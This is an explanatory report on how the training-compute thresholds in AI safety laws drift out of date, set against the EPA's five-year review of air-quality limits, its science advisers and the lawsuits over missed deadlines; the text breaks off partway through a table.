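# Periodic Expert Review of Capability Thresholds in AI Rules

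## The numbers that trigger AI safety duties and why they go out of date

Laws on the safety of advanced AI apply to only a few AI models. Each law sets a threshold, and its duties fall on developers whose models cross it. Most of the thresholds now in law are amounts of computing. For example, a developer may come under a law once it has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train one model. AI changes quickly, so a threshold that covered the handful of most powerful models in 2023 covers a rather different group in 2026. Some lawmakers have therefore arranged for officials to re-examine the number from time to time, with advice from outside experts. Regulators of air pollution, drinking water, workplace chemicals and computer exports took on similar jobs decades earlier, and their record gives some idea of what to expect.

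### What a threshold decides

A threshold determines which developers have duties, while the duties themselves are set separately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, these duties would stay the same, but many companies would no longer have them.

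A compute threshold is defined by an amount of computing, and a capability threshold by something a model can do, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. Legislatures have mostly chosen compute thresholds, while capability thresholds appear mainly in AI companies' own safety policies.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total, which is separate from speed, to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9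 × 10^20 operations, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

Outsiders can estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text (a word or part of one) on which it trains. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the model. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 is about 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same figure. This is nearly four times the EU threshold and well short of 10^26.

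Many developers publish neither number. Epoch AI then estimates the compute from the chips and the training time, or from test scores, and the errors get large. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and its 2026 data put it at 3.8 × 10^26, so the estimate crossed the legal threshold of 10^26 although the model had not changed.

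There is also no agreed rule on which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one very large run that gives a model its general knowledge, and not the fine-tuning that follows. Under the EU AI Act's explanatory text, all operations that improve the model before release count, including those used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

### The thresholds in law

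| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulator can also designate smaller models | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer's revenue of $500 million or more | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
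| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue test | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Further criteria set by decree | In force since January 2026 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the compute threshold in American state laws to the 2023 executive order. The revenue tests came later and spare small companies, even those that carry out a very large training run. The European Commission can revise its threshold, and California's law provides for a yearly review.

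Both original numbers make sense when compared with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU set its threshold just under that figure, and the executive order set one nearly five times that figure, above every model then in existence. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over the order's threshold was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

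### Why the numbers drift

Drift is the growing gap between what a threshold was meant to cover and what it covers now. It has several causes, and they do not all change the coverage in the same direction.

Training compute for frontier language models (those among the most capable of their time) has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. The 90% interval for annual growth is a factor of 4 to 6. At a factor of 5, the largest training runs exceed a threshold set at the frontier by ten times after about 17 months. AI chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, which cuts the hardware cost of a run of fixed size by roughly a third annually and brings the threshold within reach of smaller companies.

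Growth has been less steady than the average suggests. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the big companies were instead using much of their computing power for experiments with training recipes. Uneven growth is probably a problem for anyone planning to adjust a threshold on a fixed schedule.

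Developers also learn to get the same ability out of less compute, but estimates of how quickly this happens are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, describes a common method, which is to pick a level of test performance and track how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Ho's best guess is that it falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That interval is very wide for a regulator. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, it would take 10^25 in one year at Ho's best guess, in seven months at the top of the interval, and in more than three years at the bottom.

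Other researchers' estimates vary across this range. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites work estimating that better algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute every nine months, or increase it about 2.5 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates an increase of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Ho distrusts all such figures, including Ho's own. Developers often do not disclose their compute, tests become too easy within a few years, and one critic argued that an earlier paper of Ho's may have overstated the rate by as much as a factor of nine.

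In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier research had claimed for 2012 to 2023. They removed key innovations one by one in small training experiments and surveyed the literature for the rest. At small scale, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Their scaling experiments suggest that much of the remainder appears only as training runs get bigger. If that is right, developers working far below a compute threshold benefit less from new methods than the headline rate implies, and capabilities that once required training above the threshold become achievable below it more slowly.

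Some computing has moved to later training stages that a threshold captures poorly, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Heim and Koessler could reasonably ignore these stages in 2024, when fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and at most about 14%. That became harder to defend when OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the later stages on a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 is much more capable. If this speculative estimate is roughly right, GPT-5 fell below the American threshold that GPT-4.5 had crossed.

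A count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models use more of this compute because they work through many intermediate steps before each reply. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scores 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI assumes OpenAI used as the base for o1, scores 129. Some of the difference comes from extra training and some from longer answers. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

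Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on large numbers of answers from a strong one, takes even less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that this can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and for narrow abilities by more. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how far a developer can shrink a model this way. Distillation can work with about 4 billion tokens of the stronger model's output. By the formula above, training the 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes less than 10^21 operations, or under a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, on top of the small model's original training.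 An early version of New York's RAISE Act named distilled models. CSIS notes that legislators removed the reference, and suggests they realised that other techniques could produce small, powerful models just as well.

### Ordinary models above the line, strong ones below it

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. About two new models above the threshold were released each month during 2024. Second-hand counts are less reliable. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's data but counted only about 18, probably in part because it left out models with no numerical estimate.

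Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are the only models with Epoch AI compute estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had forecast around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The current count is very weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because most of the leading models of 2026 have no public compute estimate. Epoch AI's data has none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders have largely lost the ability to count the models above the threshold, so a review panel would have to get the compute figures from the developers.

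What outsiders can still do is compare compute with ability for the models whose compute they can estimate.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
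| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |

By September 2026 the top score was 166. A new model with GPT-4's compute and score would be 40 points behind, but would still be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Phi-4 scores higher than GPT-4 with less than a tenth of the compute set as the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, matches GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence than the Phi-4 one because its compute estimate is less certain. Epoch AI grades it as "likely", and the true value could easily be above the threshold.

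The index measures general ability, and a model can be generally able without being dangerous. Cyberattack skills are closer to what the laws are about. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can run it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months across all abilities since January 2026. Z.ai has done well with modest training runs before. Epoch AI estimates that training an earlier model in the series, GLM-4.7, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's figure.

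### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators keep using compute largely because they can get the figure early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out the chips can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold, because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

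Capability thresholds are much closer to what people care about, but they are harder to apply. Nobody can test a model until it has been trained. Tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A law that relied on capability alone would also need a way to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing all of them would be ruinous for start-ups and mostly wasted, since it would mean thousands of evaluations of models nobody expects to be dangerous.

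Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for a model's ability and an even cruder one for its risk, but they argue that it makes a good first filter. In their view, when a model crosses the threshold, the regulator should get information about it and the company should have to study its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to start automatically at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

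The technical basis for compute thresholds is the scaling laws, measured relationships between compute and a model's prediction error. The error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its compute figure.

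Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then leading the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly. Hooker also argued that policymakers overestimate anyone's ability to predict what will emerge at which scale, and called thresholds in their current form shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker recommended that governments that keep using compute adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine it with other measures of risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom wrote that concentrating on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so.

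Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is only to pick out the models worth a closer look. Transformer adds that if reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and ability, a law could also count reinforcement learning or even answering time, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, an approach the article calls a fudge.

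Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's view of how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are hard to reconcile with a stable relationship between compute and ability. The argument for using compute as a filter has held up better. *Keeping up with the GPTs* still finds compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, so new dangers will probably appear first at companies with very large training runs. A threshold can catch them there if it is low enough. A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-5, while one of 10^26 might well miss it. A compute threshold cannot track an ability as it spreads to smaller and cheaper models, a problem that Transformer's article explicitly sets aside.

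It is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler see rising efficiency as a reason to lower it. They would raise it if testing showed that models just above it posed little risk, or if cheaper computing brought in so many small firms that the burden of the rules exceeded the benefit. They also think the direction depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack. Indexing, which means adjusting a threshold automatically by a formula, would only hide this choice in the selection of a formula. A formula based on the growth of training runs would raise 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, five times the largest run Epoch AI has estimated. One based on Ho's best guess for efficiency gains would lower it to 10^24 in the same period, which would cover Mistral Small 3, a January 2025 model that hardly anyone considers dangerous.

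## The five-year deadline for US air-quality standards and the lawsuits that enforced it

If neither a fixed number nor a formula can settle where a threshold belongs, someone has to keep deciding. In 1977, Congress gave a regulator that job for air pollution, with a deadline every five years. That law has produced nearly 50 years of evidence on what officials do when a statute orders them to re-examine a number by a certain date.

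Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air: particulates (tiny particles of dust and soot), ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and lead. Each limit works rather like a compute threshold, in that exceeding it triggers duties. Where the air exceeds a limit, the EPA must label the area "nonattainment". The state must then write a clean-up plan, and companies that want to build or expand large plants there face stricter permits.

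### A duty to review, with discretion over the result

Section 109(d) of the act, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), sets out the review duty. The head of the EPA, called the Administrator, must "complete a thorough review" of the limits and the science behind them by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and must make such revisions "as may be appropriate". An Administrator can therefore lawfully complete a review and leave the limit unchanged, and several have done so.

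The health-based limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when setting them. A committee of outside scientists sends its recommendations about a year before each deadline. Section 109(d) lets the Administrator revise a limit early, which became important in 2024.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, describes the five-year duty as an "action-forcing device" that keeps the limits from falling too far behind the evidence. But the act has no default rule for a late review, so if the EPA misses the deadline, the old limit stays in force and nothing else happens unless someone sues.

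### The stages of a review

A review starts with a public request for new evidence and a published plan. EPA staff then write up to three documents, described in EPA's *Process of Reviewing the National Ambient Air Quality Standards*. The science assessment brings together and evaluates the research on the pollutant's effects. The risk assessment estimates how much harm would remain if the air just met the current limit or a different one. The policy assessment sets out the Administrator's options. The science committee reviews drafts of these documents, and the public can comment on them. The Administrator then publishes a proposed decision, takes further comments and issues the final decision.

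The EPA calls all this "a lengthy undertaking" but doesn't say how long each stage takes. Judge Marquez (1994) did set times for the stages in a court order in *American Lung Association v. Browner*, which gave a timetable for an overdue review of the particulate limits, based mostly on the EPA's own estimates. The science and policy assessments were then called the "criteria document" and "staff paper" but served much the same purposes.

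| Stage | Time allowed in the 1994 order |
|---|---|
| Science assessment | About 18 months, to April 1995 |
| Committee's review of the science | 4 months |
| First draft of the policy assessment | Alongside the above, to June 1995 |
| Committee's review of the policy draft | 3 months |
| Final versions of both documents | 2 months |
| Writing and publishing the proposal | 5 months |
| Public comment | 60 days |
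| Final decision and rule | 5 months |

The order has no separate line for the risk assessment. In 2018 the EPA planned to fold that work into the policy assessment anyway.

Marquez's timetable ran for three years and four months, from October 1993 to January 1997. Nearly two-thirds of that time was for writing and checking the science and policy documents, before the EPA had to start drafting a proposal. The EPA's own plan would have started at the same time and taken five years and two months.

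Other reviews have varied even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) reports that one ozone review took about seven years. The EPA planned to finish the next in about two and a half years, partly by sending the committee the draft science and policy assessments almost together. As a result, the committee's advice on the science assessment could no longer shape the policy assessment. A five-year cycle is therefore possible, but only if the agency starts each review soon after finishing the last, which it often has not done.

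### How late the reviews were

The table gives the years the EPA finished its reviews of particulates and ozone. The 1979 ozone decision came before the first statutory deadline.

| Pollutant | Finished | Years since the previous decision | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates | 1987 | n/a | Replaced the old limit with one for particles up to 10 micrometres across |
| | 1997 | 10 | Added the first limits for fine particles |
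| | 2006 | 9 | Tightened the daily fine-particle limit |
| | 2012 | 6 | Tightened the annual fine-particle limit |
| | 2020 | 8 | Kept the limits |
| | 2024 | 3 (early revision) | Tightened the annual fine-particle limit |
| Ozone | 1979 | n/a | Relaxed the limit |
| | 1993 | 14 | Kept the limit |
| | 1997 | 4 | Tightened the limit |
| | 2008 | 11 | Tightened the limit |
| | 2015 | 7 | Tightened the limit |
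| | 2020 | 5 | Kept the limit |

Excluding the early revision of 2024, the nine gaps average a little over eight years. Seven were six years or longer. The first particulate review after Congress created the duty was due in 1980, but the EPA finished it in 1987, more than six years late.

It is not entirely clear whether the five years run from the fixed date in 1980, which would put deadlines at the end of 1985, 1990 and so on, or from the day the EPA finished its last review. Marquez noticed the question in 1994 but did not need to answer it, because the EPA was late either way.

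Reviews of the other pollutants are also overdue. *NAAQS*, an April 2026 update from the law firm Jenner & Block, dates the last reviews to 2019 for sulphur dioxide, 2018 for nitrogen oxides, 2016 for lead and 2011 for carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide review is about ten years late. The ozone review was due in 2025, and by April 2026 the EPA had not even published a plan for it.

Critics of the EPA like to use a much broader figure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examines more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and finds that the agency missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is an advocacy group that campaigns against regulation. Besides the five-year reviews of the six national limits, its count includes technology rules for particular industries, which were 7.8 years late on average, and decisions on states' plans for meeting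 the limits, which were 1.9 years late.

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service gives no percentage but says that reviews of the national limits have "routinely" overrun the five years. The nine reviews in the table were about three years late on average, which is somewhat better than the institute's figure. So the institute seems to be right that lateness is normal. Its explanation is less reliable. It blames the EPA's priorities, arguing that the agency never asked Congress for relief from tight deadlines. But according to Marquez, the EPA did ask to put off the next review deadline for the national limits until 1998, and Congress refused in 1990.

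### Suing for a date

Under the Clean Air Act, private citizens, organisations and states can bring a deadline suit against the EPA Administrator for failing to carry out a mandatory duty. The plaintiffs must give 60 days' notice and show that the delay harms them. In the most recent case, *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), health and environmental groups relied on statements from members who live, work and worship where official monitors record harmful levels of fine particles. California also cited a financial harm, because it could not apply for certain federal clean-air grants for San Diego until the EPA designated the county as nonattainment.

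It is usually clear when the EPA has missed a deadline. In both 1994 and 2026 the agency did not seriously dispute that it had, and the parties argued over the new deadline. A judge can order the agency to act and set a timetable for each step. The agency can ask for longer, but it bears a "heavy" burden of showing that the plaintiffs' timetable is impossible. It has to show that it lacks the money or staff, that meeting the date would unduly jeopardise other essential programmes, or that it would have no time to consider the technical questions properly.

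The judge cannot tell the agency what to decide. In the leading case, Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas (1989), environmental groups sought an order making the EPA revise its limits on sulphur oxides. A federal appeals court in New York held that the words "as may be appropriate" leave the content of the decision to the Administrator's judgment, so a trial judge could not order a revision. But the EPA did have to make a formal decision on whether to revise the limits, which opponents could then challenge in the appeals court.

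A lawsuit over the number the EPA chose for a standard is much harder to win than one over a missed deadline, which is easy to prove. The D.C. Circuit gives the EPA what it calls "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise, and asks mainly whether the agency considered the right factors and explained its choice.

Many deadline suits end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Bloomberg Law reported in 2018 that one such decree required the EPA to propose a decision on sulphur dioxide by 25 May that year and make it final by 28 January 2019. The decree left the EPA free to change or keep the limit, and in 2019 the EPA kept it. That makes it a poor example of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's complaint that "sue-and-settle" agreements let activists set agency policy. But when an agency has several overdue tasks, plaintiffs who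 settle do get a say in which one it does first.

Anyone may sue to enforce the five-year deadline, but it can go unenforced for years if the people who normally sue prefer the current standard to the one a review would likely produce. Deadline suits used to be common. Jenner & Block finds that none were pending in April 2026, although reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue, because environmental groups expected to dislike the present EPA's conclusions. Industry has little reason to sue either. In 2018, when three reviews had stalled, an American Petroleum Institute official told Bloomberg Law he was less concerned about the delay, since he saw no need for tighter limits.

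### From a missed review to the 1997 standard

American Lung Association v. Browner is the clearest example of a court restarting a stalled review. The EPA had reviewed the science on particulates in 1982 and revised the limit in 1987, but then did not complete another review. By the early 1990s, several studies had suggested that particles were harming people at levels the limit allowed, and scientists disagreed about whether coarse or fine particles were responsible.

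The American Lung Association sued the EPA, asking for a decision by the end of 1995 or, failing that, within 18 months. The EPA admitted it had broken the law but wanted until 1 December 1998, which would have made the gap between revisions more than 11 years. It planned about three more years of scientific review and two of rule-writing, and warned that anything faster would compromise the science and leave the new rule open to challenge as arbitrary.

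Judge Marquez accepted that the EPA's plan would produce up-to-date science, but Congress had also required a review every five years, and the agency could not meet one requirement by ignoring the other. The benefits of waiting were no excuse because, as the judge wrote, "further study will always make everything better".

Marquez then cut the steps in the EPA's plan that Congress had not required. The order removed the White House budget office's review of the rule, the science committee's review of interim drafts, and the committee's part in designing the risk analysis. The committee would still review the main documents. The order also shortened the public comment period from 90 days to 60, but left the EPA's time estimate for the science assessment unchanged. The final rule was due on 31 January 1997.

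The EPA issued the final rule more than five months after the date in the order, but over 16 months before the date the agency had wanted. EPA's *Particulate Matter (PM) Air Quality Standards* dates the proposal to 13 December 1996 and the final rule to 18 July 1997. The rule set the first national limits for fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they are no more than 2.5 micrometres across. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

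The court order did not affect that figure. Carol Browner, the EPA Administrator, gave reporters and critics different accounts of how the agency arrived at such numbers. Oren (1999) quotes her as saying in December 1996 that the choice was a matter of judgment, not science, and also as saying the opposite.

Industry groups and some states challenged the rule. The D.C. Circuit (1999) sided with them, holding that the EPA had read the act in a way that gave the agency unconstitutionally open-ended power. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 2001, and in March 2002 the appeals court rejected the remaining challenges to the fine-particle limits. The lawsuits over the rule's content lasted almost five years, while the EPA had issued the rule less than three years after Marquez's order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards* (2005),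 regulators were "only now" putting the standards into practice eight years after the EPA issued them. The EPA thought the standards could save thousands of lives a year, at an annual cost of $8.6 billion. By 2005 the next review was also overdue.

### The 2024 standard and the attempt to undo it

In December 2020 the EPA finished a full five-year review and kept the annual fine-particle limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter, the level it had set in 2012. The science committee had split on whether to keep that limit. Several groups sued. After President Biden took office in January 2021, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to put the case on hold, and it was still on hold more than five years later.

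The EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the limit. It wrote a supplement to its 2019 science assessment, covering newer studies relevant to whether the limit was adequate (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). This time the whole committee thought 12 was too high. On 7 February 2024, two years and eight months after the announcement, the EPA lowered the limit to 9.

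Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in December 2024. After President Trump returned to office in January, the EPA asked for time to reconsider and twice told the court that it intended to write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the judges to strike down its own rule. That would have restored the limit of 12 without a new proposal, public comment or any scientific case for the older number. Vargas sees this as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove rules it would otherwise have to repeal through the normal procedure.

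The EPA's main argument was now that section 109(d) requires a "thorough review" before any revision, early or not, and it admitted that the 2022 supplement was not one. On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected this argument. The word "thorough" appears in the sentence about the five-year review but not in the one about early revisions, and the judges thought Congress intended the difference. Requiring a full review every time would also stop the EPA from responding promptly to new science, which would defeat the purpose of the review duty. The court also rejected the argument that the EPA should have considered costs.

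That ruling makes it easier to change a limit quickly, in either direction. A lawyer at Bracewell, a law firm, says the present EPA could now reopen the fine-particle limit without a thorough review (Bracewell, 2026). Loosening the limit would still be hard, because the EPA would have to justify the change on health grounds without considering costs. An early revision also doesn't reset the five-year deadline, since the court said the EPA must still carry out a thorough review every five years. The last full review of particulates was in December 2020, so the next was apparently due at the end of 2025, even though the limit was then less than two years old.

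Meanwhile the 2024 limit had little practical effect, because the EPA had not said which areas exceeded it. The act gave the agency two years, until 7 February 2026. It missed that deadline, and in April health groups and a coalition of states and local governments sued. On 17 July the federal court in Northern California ruled against the EPA. The new deadline is 6 February 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*. The EPA had also missed its October 2017 deadline for naming areas under the 2015 ozone limit, and it posted the last of them in July 2018, the month by which a court had ordered it to finish, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Implementation of 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*.

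The EPA has begun to comply this time as well. On 2 October it notified the states of its approach and opened a 30-day comment period, but said it did not believe the limit should take effect (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026). Business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court on 28 August to hear the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber coalition files petition for certiorari in the Supreme Court*, 2026). They want the court to decide whether the EPA can revise a limit early without a thorough review, and whether it must consider costs when it does. Jones found no sign by mid-November that the court had agreed to take the case.

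Since December 2020 the EPA has finished a review, reversed the result and then tried to reverse it again, with no change in the wording of the act. The five-year duty required the agency to reconsider the limit by a set date but didn't stop it from changing the limit sooner. The 2024 number stayed in place because the D.C. Circuit insisted that the agency follow a proper procedure to change it.

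### Whether court dates rush the agency

Agencies facing a deadline suit tend to say that a fast schedule will harm their work. The EPA made this prediction in 1994, and its 1997 rule is a reasonable test of it. The rule's fine-particle limits survived every challenge. The 1999 setback came from a constitutional theory that the Supreme Court later rejected, and more time for science would not have prevented it. But the D.C. Circuit also threw out the revised limit for larger particles in 1999 because the EPA had chosen a poor way to measure coarse particles, and the EPA removed that limit from its regulations in 2004. A slower review might have caught the problem, but nothing in the record ties the mistake to the timetable.

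The particulate review that finished in 2012 ended in much the same way. It was overdue early that year, when the American Lung Association asked a court, in its *Application for Preliminary and Permanent Injunction* (2012), to order a decision by 15 October. The plaintiffs argued in a later brief from the law group Earthjustice that the EPA's schedule was too slow and that a decision by 14 December was possible. The EPA signed the rule on 14 December, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2014.

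In 2026 the plaintiffs asked for the list of areas within 150 days. The EPA called this impossible but did little to prove it. It listed 15 steps it would have to take without saying how long any of them would take, and at first it refused to suggest another date. It did not claim to be short of money or staff. The plaintiffs could also point to the EPA's 2024 plan, which had allowed 120 days between notifying the states and finishing the list. The court eventually set a date nearly eight weeks later than the plaintiffs wanted.

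The faster schedule under the 1994 court order gave scientists and the public fewer chances to comment. But the EPA has made bigger cuts on its own initiative. In 2018 it disbanded the specialist panel that had been advising on particulates and set out to finish both the particulate and ozone reviews by the end of 2020. The science committee found that neither draft science assessment was comprehensive and systematic, and it asked for help from outside experts. This is the best-documented case in which haste may have damaged a review, and the EPA, not a court, had set the schedule.

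The idea that court dates crowd out other work is harder to test, because nobody can see what the EPA would have done without them. The particulate order of 1994 did not stop the ozone review, which finished on the same day as the particulate review in July 1997. The next decisions on both pollutants came nine years or more later, but the earlier gaps had been just as long, so the order probably wasn't to blame. The events of 2018 fit the idea better. The sulphur dioxide review had a court date and ended with a decision in 2019, while a member of the science committee told Bloomberg Law that the particulate review was already at least a year behind. Yet all three of the stalled reviews, including the one for sulphur dioxide, also faced problems with the committee, which had not met since September and whose new chair had still not started work.

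## How the air-quality science committee's advice was used and overridden

Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), whose troubles slowed the 2018 reviews, in the same 1977 amendments that set the five-year deadline. An earlier group of outside scientists had advised on air quality since 1968, but it had no basis in statute. A former CASAC chair, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (2008), recalled that the EPA "did not necessarily feel obliged" to follow that group's advice. In the 1970s the agency abolished the group over its members' objections, while they were drafting a report that called for a complete review of the science behind the limits.

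The EPA cannot abolish CASAC, but the Administrator appoints all seven members. The Clean Air Act reserves one seat for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, one for a physician and one for a representative of state air pollution agencies. Most members have come from universities and private research institutes, and they have generally served two three-year terms. Seven people can't cover everything from lung disease to crop damage, so the EPA has usually added a panel of specialists for each pollutant. The particulate and ozone panels of the mid-2000s had 22 and 23 members. The committee and the public can suggest names for a panel, but the EPA chooses its members.

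The committee is formally required to carry out its own review of every limit every five years, but in practice it has reviewed the documents that EPA staff write. For decades it ended each review with a "closure letter" stating that the staff's work gave the Administrator an adequate scientific basis for a decision, then left the Administrator to choose the limit. This probably worked smoothly in part because the staff's suggested ranges could be very wide. In 1997 the staff suggested a daily fine-particle limit of 20 to 65 micrograms per cubic metre, and the Administrator chose 65.

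### The duty to explain

The Administrator may reject the committee's advice, but the act requires the EPA to describe that advice when it proposes a limit and to explain any important way the proposal departs from it. The final rule must include the same explanation. Congress also wanted the committee's views in the official record so that judges could consider them. Anyone who sues over a limit can cite the advice and ask the court whether the EPA answered it properly.

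The duty applies only once the EPA publishes a proposal. In 1990 EPA staff recommended a lead limit no higher than the existing one and no lower than a third of it, with more frequent sampling. The agency took no action and never formally published a decision, so it did not have to explain itself.

### Two departures from the advice

In 2006 and 2008 the EPA set weaker limits than the committee had recommended. Fine-particle figures below are in micrograms per cubic metre and ozone figures are in parts per billion.

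| | Fine particles, annual limit (2006) | Ozone (2008) |
|---|---|---|
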